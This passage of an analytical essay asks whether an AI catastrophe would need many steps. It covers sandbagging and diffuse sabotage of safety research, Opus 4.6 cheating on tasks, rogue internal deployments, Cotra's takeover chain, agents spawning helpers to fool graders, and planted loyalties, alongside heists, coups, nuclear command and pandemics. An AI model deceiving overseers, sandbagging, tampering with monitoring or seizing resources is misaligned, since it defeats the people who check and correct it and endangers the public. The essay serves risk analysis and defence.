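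Reading the model's reasoning may not help either. A model planning a theft probably has to work out the details in writing, but it can give a mediocre answer without thinking first. In its February case, Anthropic therefore relied mostly on evidence that Opus 4.6 wasn't inclined to sandbag, and rated every other protection as weak.

METR thought that this relied too heavily on Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal a model's bad intentions. It made the same objection about data poisoning and influence on governments. Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave better. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in quite the same way. Cheating on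 a task is very different from sabotaging safety research, but the missed cheating suggests that the assessment could have missed other things.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low. In its updated review in March, METR (2026) said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about dramatic failures but much weaker evidence about diffuse sabotage, which could succeed without producing an incident.

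The best reassurance is Anthropic's argument in April that rare, mild sandbagging might escape notice but wouldn't do much damage, while researchers would notice anything frequent and severe. The company doubted that selective sandbagging could make staff draw fundamentally wrong conclusions about a project that was somebody's main priority, or more than quadruple the time needed to build a particular safeguard. But a fourfold delay could be serious, because a safeguard planned for six weeks would take 24, and the company might have a more dangerous model by then.

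I would expect the argument to hold best for work that people can check, such as code that either runs or fails.

 It is less convincing for the choice of research directions, because nobody sees the better idea that the AI kept to itself.

Researchers check Claude's work because it makes honest mistakes, and those checks also give some protection against deliberate ones. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models improve and people have less reason to keep checking. Mowshowitz thinks deliberate sandbagging would probably come to light over time. He thinks it is harder to catch the somewhat worse work that models already do when they lack motivation, but he doesn't consider the effect large enough to be a serious problem yet.

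Diffuse sabotage may have no decisive step, like the gradual catastrophes that Kasirzadeh and others describe, but it can also make a decisive step possible. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 describes a model that slightly misrepresents one research result after another until the company trusts an inadequate safeguard, which the model then exploits. Someone who saw only the exploit would think the catastrophe had taken a single step, although the AI had spent months preparing for it.

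### Sabotage at other developers

A model can carry out the same sabotage inside any company that uses it for AI research, where its developer can see much less. In February, Anthropic relied mainly on two things to address this risk: its evidence that Claude had no consistent goal of sabotaging anyone, and the chance that the customer's staff would notice clumsy or inexplicable actions. Its terms also forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing frontier models, though privacy rules limit enforcement. In tests, Claude models tended to view Anthropic more favourably than its rivals, but Anthropic did not think this amounted to a tendency to sabotage them.

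METR wanted the report to state that its conclusions would need to be reassessed if a major developer began using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had included such a condition in its 2025 report but left it out of this one.

When the companies use the same model, their checks are also less independent, because the model may make the same mistake in two companies' experiments, deliberately or not. METR recommends using several different models for important reviews, partly because a signal that corrupts one copy of a model might also corrupt a monitor built from the same model.

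## Seizing computers, money or political power

Sabotage weakens the people who could stop an AI, but it doesn't give the AI anything to act with. To act, it would need computers to run on, money to pay for them, or authority over people who have weapons. All of these can change hands within hours, but keeping them usually takes much longer and often depends on other people's cooperation.

### Computers inside the company

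The nearest computers an AI could seize are its developer's own, where it could set up a rogue internal deployment of unmonitored copies of itself. Anthropic described two forms of this in February. The AI could start a complete copy of itself on separate chips, or it could use an account with special privileges to send requests to copies that are already running.

Either form might take only one command. Engineers start new agents all day, and an agent with an engineer's credentials could start one with instructions it wrote itself and the monitoring switched off. The second form needs no extra chips and may be harder to spot. Anthropic thought that many of its staff might notice chips in use for no apparent reason, but fewer would notice a large volume of unexplained requests.

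Even the first form could be small by a large company's standards. Suppose one copy of the model fills 16 chips and can serve 50 agents at once. A thousand rogue agents would then need 320 chips, or 0.064% of a stock of 500,000.

Anthropic rated its monitoring as only a weak protection here, partly because one successful launch could have serious consequences. But the launch achieves little unless the agents can then work undetected for a long time. An agent that runs for months also has to get past safeguards designed after it started. Anthropic counts an episode that lasts less than a few days as targeted sabotage instead.

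The developer can still cut the power, so the launch isn't irreversible in the way that weight exfiltration is. It can be corrected as long as somebody can find the agents and switch them off. This fits Anthropic's remark, in its advice to the whole industry, that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage.

### From a foothold to a takeover

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had just helped investigate the intrusion at Hugging Face, described how AI agents could take over the world by "first taking over the AI company itself" (quoted in Platformer). She explained the steps in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. The last column of the table adds to her account.

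| Link | What would happen | What people could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden foothold | Between 100 and 10,000 agents run that no person launched | Account for every agent and chip, and shut down the strays |
| Compromised security | The agents tamper with the records and tools that staff use to watch them | Check those records against others that the agents can't reach |
| Newer models drawn in | The agents send each new model instructions for joining them, or poison its training data | Train and test new models on separate systems |
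| Control of the company | Staff hand more and more research and operations to AI | Keep some of the work, or stop handing over more |
| Dependent governments | Officials and armed forces come to rely on the company's models | Use several suppliers and keep people who can do the work |
| Hard power | The agents use weapons, robots and factories that AI already runs | Fight, if people still control enough weapons |

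Much of this requires no hostile act. Staff hand over research because AI does it faster, and governments adopt the models because their rivals have them. While that happens, the rogue agents mostly just need to survive. Cotra expects them to benefit from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so progress keeps accelerating.

The second link seems the most likely to contain the decisive step. Before that step, a single engineer could end the attempt by counting the running agents. Afterwards the count may be false, as in Shlegeris's data centre, unless staff can check it against something the agents can't reach, such as the electricity meter.

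Cotra doubts that anybody would notice within six months, because companies' agents already make so many strange mistakes that nobody would see one more as evidence of a conspiracy, and because staff increasingly use AI to investigate AI. She told Dwarkesh Podcast that more time would give people more chances to notice, but that it isn't obvious the agents would get caught if the process took twice as long.

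This seems too pessimistic about a company that is deliberately looking. Unlike a sloppy analysis, a thousand running agents that nobody at the company started have very few innocent explanations. Finding them would give the company incriminating evidence, which diffuse sabotage rarely leaves.

The number of steps also provides some protection. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, all six would happen only about 12% of the time. Cotra gives no such numbers. But the agents could retry some steps after failing. Suppose the company finishes a new model every three weeks, and the agents have a 30% chance of recruiting each one. Over six months they would have eight attempts and about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

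In August, Cotra thought agents would probably be able to establish the hidden foothold within six months unless security improved dramatically. That forecast covers the first step, and she is much less certain how soon AI will greatly accelerate its own development. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed her, is more worried about what happens if a company decides to slow down after the agents have spread. He compares removing them to getting rid of mosquitoes in Florida.

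### Agents that never planned a takeover

The agents that begin this process don't need to want power. They might not even run for more than a day.

Suppose an agent has an impossible task and a fixed budget of computing time. It starts 200 helpers with no such budget and tells them to find ways of fooling the grader. The first agent's run ends that evening, but the helpers continue, share what they learn and start more helpers. Cotra expects a kind of evolution to follow, in which any instructions that lead agents to protect and enlarge the group are the ones agents still pass on a month later.

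Short-sighted AI agents could together make a later takeover easier, even though a model that cares only about today's task gains nothing from months of preparation. One agent might leave behind a stolen password and another a disabled monitor, each for its own immediate purposes. A later model that wanted power could use both.

Spreading an attack across agents also makes it look less serious. Fifty violations by one agent would alarm anyone who read its record. If fifty agents commit one violation each, every record shows a minor lapse, though the company has had just as many chances to catch the attack. A monitor that grades each episode separately could miss the pattern.

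Narrow motives could also lead to a takeover in another way. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, considered a model whose only goal is to get high scores. It could flatter the people who judge it, write code that breaks their tests, or forge the logs they read. If people discover any of these tricks, they can go back and lower the score, unless AI systems have already disempowered them. Training might therefore teach the model to stop cheating, or to cheat only when nobody can correct the result. Christiano thought it was unclear which would happen.

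In the second case, defenders might see few smaller attempts before the serious one. The agents in July were noisy and paid little attention to human observers, which is mildly reassuring. Cotra thinks they could easily have behaved differently. They were trying to fool an automatic grader, and if they had expected people to check their work, they might have put the same effort into staying quiet.

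### Stolen money

Thieves can take money much faster than they can build a hidden workforce. Whether anyone can get the money back depends largely on where it goes next.

In February 2016, thieves tried to steal $951 million that Bangladesh's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to TBS Graduates' *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*, the thieves spent months preparing, during which they got into the bank's systems and captured two officials' login details. On February 4, the day before the Bangladeshi weekend, they sent 35 payment requests.

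Most of the payments never went through. Fortune (2016) reported that $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines and then casinos, while the thieves used malware to delay discovery. Another $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where the receiving bank stopped it, according to PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*. The thieves therefore got about 8.5% of what they had requested.

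By luck, the address of the Philippine bank branch contained the word "Jupiter", also the name of a company under US sanctions, which led staff in New York to look more closely. But staff at each bank along the route also had their own reasons to be suspicious and a separate chance to stop the transfers. Once the money reached the casinos, it was much harder to recover. The Express Tribune (2019) reported that, three years later, Bangladesh had got back only $15 million of the $81 million.

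In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in a theft that involved no such chain of banks. They broke into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. Several people then approved what looked like a routine payment, which gave the hackers control of the wallet holding the money. Bybit had required several approvals for safety, but they all relied on the same altered page.

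Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said investigators could still trace more than two-thirds of the money, but that less than 4% was frozen. Unlike the thief who robbed The DAO, Bybit's thieves could move the money immediately.

The April 2022 attack on Beanstalk is a better test of what counts as one step. Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, and people who deposited money in Beanstalk could vote on changes to its program. A two-thirds majority could pass an emergency change and carry it out immediately once the proposal had been public for 24 hours.

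The attacker first deposited about 212,000 of Beanstalk's coins, enough to gain the right to make proposals, and then posted two that appeared to be for a $250,000 donation to Ukraine. At a public meeting after the theft, Beanstalk's founders said these were the first proposals from outside their circle of contributors. They had found this strange, but "didn't think much of it".

Reading the proposal more carefully might not have prevented the attack. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the malicious proposal gave only an address where the attacker would later install a program, so nobody could inspect the code in advance. A little over a day later, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. The borrower has to repay such a loan within the same transaction, or the whole transaction is cancelled. In that one transaction, which included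 more than 20 operations, the attacker used the money to get about 67% of the votes, installed the program, passed the proposal, emptied the fund and repaid the loan.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations of this kind, puts the damage from the Beanstalk attack at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. The founders explained that the lower figure leaves out Beanstalk's own coins, which became worthless.

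So one transaction completed the theft, but the fund's defenders had about a day to question the proposals. *Blockchain Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the final transaction was then publicly visible for about 30 seconds before the network confirmed it. An automatic system might have paused the fund in that time, though a person probably couldn't have. Defenders can't count on even 30 seconds. In a theft from Revest Protocol the month before, the transactions became visible only when the network confirmed them.

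Beanstalk's mistake was to put its delay before the vote. If it had required an hour between the vote and the payment, a flash loan would have been useless, and the attacker would have needed a billion dollars from another source. Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives votes only to people who lock up their coins, and gives more votes for longer lockups, up to four years. Wango and colleagues found no record of a successful flash-loan attack on Curve's voting system.

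A delay protects only against the actions it covers. UPCX, a payment network, made users wait before withdrawing money but exempted its administrators. In April 2025, a thief who had taken over an administrator's account changed the program to skip the delay and removed about $70 million in one transaction.

AI agents can carry out some thefts of this kind in simulations. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic reported that AI models had together successfully attacked 207 of 405 blockchain programs that real thieves had exploited since 2020, stealing a simulated total of $550 million. The total was $4.6 million for programs that thieves had exploited only after the models' training data ended. Those results are a year old, and models have become much better at hacking since.

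Thefts of this size are not catastrophes in themselves. Bybit borrowed money to cover its loss and stayed open. The money would matter to an AI mainly for what the AI could buy with it. At the $29,000 a month estimated earlier for running one copy of a large model, Beanstalk's $76 million would pay for a thousand copies for about two and a half months, and Bybit's $1.5 billion would pay for over four years. But a thousand copies would need 16,000 chips, and a company with that many to rent would normally want to know who its customer was. The AI would still have to launder the money and deceive a supplier, and either step could expose it.

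### Coups

Political power can also change hands quickly, or appear to. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 members had entered the building and voted unanimously to end it. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and Yoon complied with the vote before dawn.

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed. Naunihal Singh, who studied military coups in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that the outcome depends largely on what officers expect one another to do. Most of them want to be on the winning side and avoid a civil war. Plotters therefore often seize the radio station to convince everyone that they have already won. A few hundred soldiers may be enough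 if the rest of the army believes them.

Before that, the plotters have to recruit people without being reported. If a plan needs 200 people and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the plan has about a 13% chance of staying secret. With ten people, the chance is about 90%.

They also need many people to cooperate afterwards. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and his military allies occupied Berlin's government buildings in one morning. Civil servants refused to follow his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up four days later.

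AI could do the work of many of those people, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They are mainly concerned with people using AI to seize power, rather than AI seizing it for itself. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. The leaders of an AI company might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Somebody could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the model could pass that loyalty on to its successors.

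Planting a secret loyalty in an AI model comes closest to a single decisive act. If an engineer did this and an army later installed the model in 10,000 drones, the engineer would not have to persuade 10,000 soldiers, because every drone would share that loyalty. This could become dangerous before AI made up most of an army's forces, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

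However, years of testing and purchasing might separate the engineer's act from the coup, and the engineer could not make the army choose that model. The loyalty would be decisive only if the tests couldn't detect it. Otherwise, the decisive step might be the army's decision to put the same model in all its drones.

Soldiers can refuse an order to attack their own parliament, and developers could train AI systems to refuse it too. But governments have reasons to want models that refuse less. Anthropic described lightly retraining a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for classified work to reduce refusals. In tests, the model was significantly more willing to help with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, in some cases more than Anthropic had intended. This suggests that a developer could weaken such a safeguard without meaning to, though it is very far from evidence that the model would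 help with a coup.

### Influence on officials

An AI could gain political influence without a coup by shaping the information and ideas that reach important officials. Anthropic calls this "decision sabotage" when a model does it to increase its own power or serve some other interest. Suppose a minister reads a model's two-page summary of a new 200-page report every evening. The model could leave out one good objection each time, and the minister would have no particular reason to look for it.

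A model that left out one objection would rarely change what a government does. It would have to make such choices across many conversations with officials and their advisers, without the slant becoming obvious, so Anthropic rated the pathway as high in frequency. Anthropic also thought that governments accounted for a large majority of the risk outside AI developers' own use of the models.

The exception would be a decision that one person has to make in a hurry. If a president has an hour to decide whether to declare a state of emergency, one false summary could matter more than a year of slightly slanted ones. But the model would have to be summarizing information for the president at that moment, and the president would have to trust its summary over the people in the room.

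Anthropic was most reassured that Opus 4.6 showed no consistent inclination to manipulate governments, because occasional lapses would not be enough for a plan that needs constant effort. It was less sure it could rule out a hidden behaviour planted by a hostile country, because it can see little of how governments use its models. It also expected governments to adopt AI cautiously, though this reassurance could weaken quickly. Anthropic said it would need to reconsider its conclusions if a major government that uses Claude came to rely heavily on any language model for high-stakes decisions.

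In a 2023 talk, Christiano described a world that such reliance might lead to, in which AI systems run factories, enforce laws and fight wars, and other AI systems do most of the checking. He thought AI systems in that world could probably disempower humanity if they all tried to, and he expected this to be true even in futures that turn out well. People would be relying on the systems not to try. If the systems did try, a coup could succeed in a morning, and a general strike could not undo it.

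## Pathogens and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons and pathogens are the clearest candidates for a single irreversible action, because nobody can call back a missile in flight or a virus that has started to spread. By contrast, South Korea's president could still call back the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly in December 2024. But a launch or a release requires many earlier acts, and one launch or one infection becomes a global catastrophe only if much more happens afterwards.

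### Launching a nuclear weapon

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule that order. If warning systems detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with senior officials, hears the options and chooses a plan. The president then confirms their identity with codes from a card and sends the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service (2024) also cites Bruce Blair, an expert on these procedures, who said that land-based missiles would fire within two minutes and submarines within 15, with no way to reverse the order.

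Below the president, nobody can use a nuclear weapon alone. PolicyRisk describes the "two-man rule", which requires at least two authorised people to act together, so the second person has a chance to stop a launch. If each of two officers would wrongly agree to a launch one time in 1,000, and they judge independently, both would wrongly agree only one time in a million.

An incident aboard a Soviet submarine near Cuba in 1962 shows how much one extra person can matter. Firing the submarine's nuclear torpedo normally required only the consent of the captain and the political officer. Another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and refused his consent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that any other submarine in those waters would have fired that day. Accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing, so this claim may be too confident.

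The two-person rule mainly protects against unauthorised launches. It protects much less against a president who orders a launch by mistake, because the crews' job is to carry out a valid order. An AI aiming to start a nuclear war could therefore try to mislead one person, the president, instead of corrupting pairs of officers at many sites. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten of those minutes to decide.

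US warning systems gave several false alarms during the Cold War. In November 1979, computers showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. They could do this because the sensors did not depend on the computers that had shown the attack.

### Putting AI inside the chain

If one AI model combined the satellite and radar data, wrote the president's summary and advised the generals, everyone in the emergency conference could see the same false report of an attack. They would still have to agree, but as with the approvals at Bybit, their agreement would give very little protection against error. In the example of the two officers, the chance of a wrongful launch could rise from one in a million to nearly one in 1,000.

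Under US policy, only humans can decide to use nuclear weapons, and President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, endorsed the same principle in 2024. Erin Dumbacher, who worked on that commitment in government, considers inaccurate information the key AI risk in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, whether it enters the intelligence and command systems or reaches leaders through faked videos during a crisis. Keeping a human in charge doesn't solve this problem, because that person may be deciding how to respond to an attack that isn't happening.

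More time would help, and the United States has enough weapons that would survive a first strike for the president to wait and retaliate later. Dumbacher describes a proposal in which the president would decide during an attack but order the military to wait until a set hour. The president could presumably cancel the order before then if the attack turned out to be a false alarm. This correction window would be similar to Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the idea, because it might weaken deterrence and worry allies.

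A launch also leads to global war only if other countries respond. If an AI caused one missile to fire and then became perfectly honest, it could tell both governments what had happened, and they might hold back. By Christiano's test, that launch would not be sufficient. If the AI caused a whole arsenal to fire, a confession would come too late to save the people targeted. After a single launch, human leaders who believe they are defending their countries would take most of the later steps toward war, so an AI might need to do very little itself.

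### Releasing a pathogen

A president's order sets a prepared nuclear system in motion, but someone planning a pathogen attack has to build the system first. A RAND study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists acquiring, designing, processing, weaponising and deploying the pathogen as steps. An AI would need people or very capable robots to do the physical work.

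Those people could refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. Suppliers and laboratory managers might notice something odd. The number of real chances this adds to stop the project depends on how much of it each person sees, because someone who handles one harmless-looking part has little reason to report it.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, records the sceptical view that pathogens and nuclear weapons require real-world expertise that AI cannot supply. Another sceptical argument is that even capable groups avoid these weapons, partly because they can't protect themselves from the effects. This argument seems weaker for an AI, which can't catch a disease, though it would still be harmed if the people who run its power stations fell ill.

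Releasing a pathogen is irreversible because nobody can recall it, but people can sometimes contain it. SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003, and health workers stopped it within months by finding and isolating cases. The same approach failed against COVID-19 in most of the world. If cases double every four days, ten infections become about 1,800 in a month. People therefore have some time to contain a pathogen after its release, but not much, and an attacker who planned for wide and rapid spread could leave them even less.

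### RAND's extinction study

Michael Vermeer, lead author of RAND's May 2025 study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team counted only the death of every human being as extinction, a much higher bar than a terrible war or pandemic. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try.

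| Scenario | What extinction would require | RAND's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Killing people far from any explosion, including through famine and cold | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Near-total lethality, global spread, then reaching isolated survivors | Unable to say how likely, but unable to rule it out |
| Deliberate global heating | Secretly making vast amounts of very powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

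Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave over 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would need a way to reach them.

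The global heating scenario is the least like a single act. It would take a few hundred megatons of gas. That is less than the weight of plastic people make each year, but producing it would still be an enormous industrial operation to hide from international monitors. So the scenario that RAND found to be the clearest extinction threat is also the slowest, and would probably give people the most chances to notice it.

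Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need in all three scenarios: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to keep running without people, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. The team thought the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these. They also thought somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

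Several of these requirements could give some warning, since factories and robots are harder to hide than a few lines of code. But the warning helps only if people are prepared to act on it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about a "robot insurgency", in which participants emphasized what governments build before a crisis, including tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

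### Extinction is a high bar

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that an AI could take control without killing nearly everyone first. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. Once an AI had control, the group says, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

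This is a strong objection to using RAND's study as a measure of catastrophe in general. Permanent loss of human control is also a catastrophe, and RAND's calculations about survivors don't apply to it. An AI might even be able to take control with a threat alone, without carrying out the irreversible act.

However, Rotterdam is a poor example of a single decisive act. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion. Germany then needed soldiers, police and cooperative officials to hold the Netherlands, and lost it five years later. The example shows that taking control may require few deaths, but not that taking or keeping it requires few steps.

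### Could a more capable AI hide the steps?

Yudkowsky argues that an AI could work through these stages out of its victims' sight. In his 2022 version of the story, an AI pays a stranger, who doesn't know who is paying, to mix the ingredients for molecule-sized machines. The machines copy themselves, spread around the world and wait, and then everyone dies within the same second. Habryka also expected this kind of threat to remain after developers had prevented every backdoor.

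The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario still takes many steps, but the people it deals with see only a few, and those look like ordinary business. There may be nobody left to react by the time the attack is visible. If a system could do this, RAND's long list of requirements would offer much less protection, because few of them would give people a chance to stop the attack.

It is doubtful whether a plan like this would work the first time. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that treats AI as a major risk, tells a similar story in which an AI secretly makes a weapon, uses it, and "the story is over". A commenter objects that no plan in history has worked that perfectly and that an AI would have no test data on overpowering all of humanity at once. Simulations could replace some tests, but if the AI still needed real experiments, a failed one could expose it.

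In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable steals its own weights, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic, and nobody suspects that an AI is responsible. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable gets past. For instance, better laboratory security might have stopped the pandemic. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that a smarter AI would choose another route, though people could guard many other routes too.

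An AI that killed everyone would also have to keep itself running. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that did this today would destroy itself, because people run the power grid and make the chips it needs. It estimates that those chips last five to seven years. An AI could learn to replace all these people first, but people would notice an AI practising chip manufacturing much more easily than one hiding its intentions. A commenter replies that an AI working on the problem would find partial solutions that the argument overlooks. For example, it might keep some people alive to do the work.

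That weakens an AI's reason to cause sudden extinction more than its reason to seize control. It also gives no protection against an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, or against people who use AI to start a pandemic.

### Where AI assistance stands

Over 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Report reviews the evidence for governments without recommending particular policies, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The experts judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) repeated that judgment in September, adding that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. But the Report came out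 in February, and models have improved a great deal since.

Its findings on biology were less reassuring. Leading systems already matched or exceeded experts on tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and AI agents could operate some laboratory equipment. These tests don't show that a beginner could make a weapon with AI's help, because making one also takes practical skill. Even so, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make such weapons.

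AI may help a human attacker most by replacing the experts they would otherwise have to recruit. As with a coup, a plot that needs fewer people is more likely to stay secret. The attacker still has to complete every stage, but fewer people could stop the attack.

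## What a long attack gives the defenders

Defenders may be able to stop an attack that needs many steps by blocking just one, because the attacker has to complete them all. This is the main reason to fear long attacks less than short ones. But the defenders benefit only if they notice a step, establish that an AI is responsible for it, and intervene before the decisive step.

Defenders can notice an incident without being able to prove whether it was an attack. Anthropic's staff noticed when an unmonitored sub-agent deleted other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but a clumsy attack would have looked much the same as an honest mistake, and as ai.rud.is points out, the company can't confirm its belief because it has no monitoring record.

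Even with proof, defenders may be unable to act. Investigators could trace most of the money stolen from Bybit, for example, but froze very little of it.

How much evidence people need depends on the action they are considering. An engineer can pause one odd-looking agent on a hunch, because a pause disrupts almost nothing. Withdrawing a model that a whole company relies on takes much stronger evidence. A long attack therefore helps defenders more if they can act on weak suspicions without causing much disruption.

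### Breaking one link

The best-known version of the argument comes from a paper from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides a computer intrusion into seven phases. The intruder researches a target, builds a malicious file, delivers it, triggers it, installs a lasting way in, sets up remote control and only then does what they came to do. The paper calls these phases a "kill chain", a term the US military uses for the steps from finding a target to striking it. The defenders can stop that attempt by blocking any one phase.

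In March 2009, somebody sent five users an email about an aerospace conference, with a PDF that would have installed a backdoor. Lockheed Martin's analysts stopped the attack and recorded its features. The next day, a similar email came from the same address with the same backdoor. The third attempt, almost three weeks later, came from a new email address with a PowerPoint file about celebrities without makeup, and it exploited a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. But the attacker had reused the backdoor and an internet address from the second attempt, and the analysts stopped it too.

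Hutchins and colleagues conclude that repetition is a liability for attackers and that attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. The 2009 case is good evidence for the first conclusion but weaker evidence for the second, because the company could write only about intruders it had caught.

The defenders also had an advantage they might lack against an AI. An email filter detects and blocks a dangerous message in a single step, and nobody has to prove who sent it. Blocking an AI agent's work is harder when most of that work is legitimate.

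An agent working for its own developer already has access, so it skips most of the attack chain. The defenders may be able to stop it only in the final phase, though that phase may still contain a hundred steps.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the defenders have a chance d of noticing each step, and their luck on one step doesn't affect their luck on the next. Their chance of missing all n steps is (1 − d)^n, so their chance of noticing at least one is

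1 − (1 − d)^n.

If d, the defenders' chance of noticing any given step, is 5%, they have a 64% chance of noticing at least one step in a 20-step attack. With 100 steps, the chance rises to 99.4%. But if the decisive step comes right after the twentieth, they have only a 64% chance of noticing the attack before then, even if it continues for 80 more steps.

The assumption of independence is the easiest to doubt, because one gap in monitoring can hide every step of an attack. The Next Web describes such a gap at Anthropic, which has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors who rate the models' answers. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers never saw any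 of it. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, but during the gap, repeated suspicious exchanges would have been no more likely to trigger an alarm than a single one.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a blind spot covers the whole attack. The chance of noticing a 100-step attack then falls from 99.4% to about 70%. If noticing leads to proof half the time, and proof leads to timely action half the time, the chance of stopping the attack is about 17%.

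| Steps before the decisive one | Chance of noticing any | With a 30% chance of a blind spot | If proof and timely action must follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 64% | 45% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 70% | 17.4% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 70% | 17.5% |

These inputs are invented, but they show where a longer attack stops helping the defenders. Going from 20 steps to 100 improves their position considerably, but going from 100 to 1,000 does almost nothing, because the remaining risk is that they have a blind spot or fail to respond.

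The last column may be too pessimistic. It assumes that the defenders get only one chance at proof and one at action, however many steps they notice. If every noticed step gave them a new chance at both, each step would have a 1.25% chance of leading to timely action. Over 100 steps, that gives about a 72% chance of stopping the attack, or 50% after allowing for the blind spot. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Staff who dismiss one strange result as a glitch will be inclined to dismiss the next, but after several, someone may start to doubt that explanation.

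A 5% chance of detection per step is also a high estimate when the steps look like ordinary work, as they do in diffuse sabotage. If the chance is 0.1%, the defenders have less than a 10% chance of noticing anything even after 100 steps.

### Slow intruders and fast ones

Records of intrusions by humans show how long attackers can remain undetected. Much of the best-known data comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that helps organisations after break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on over 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

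In the median case, the intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone found out, up from 11 days the year before. Intruders who wanted to stay hidden went undetected for much longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as remote IT workers. Cases involving a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days.

The IT workers are probably the closest human parallel to a misaligned AI agent, because their employers gave them access and expected them to use it. Mandiant also found that some of the most persistent intruders used legitimate credentials and built-in tools, which made them look like administrators doing their jobs.

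Companies can also lose evidence during such delays. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days, so a company that discovers an intruder after 393 days may have no record of how they got in. It may then be unable to establish what happened or be sure that it has removed the intruder completely.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%, often to demand a ransom. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would not reveal itself this way. All these figures also exclude intrusions that nobody has found, so they may understate how long the typical intruder lasts.

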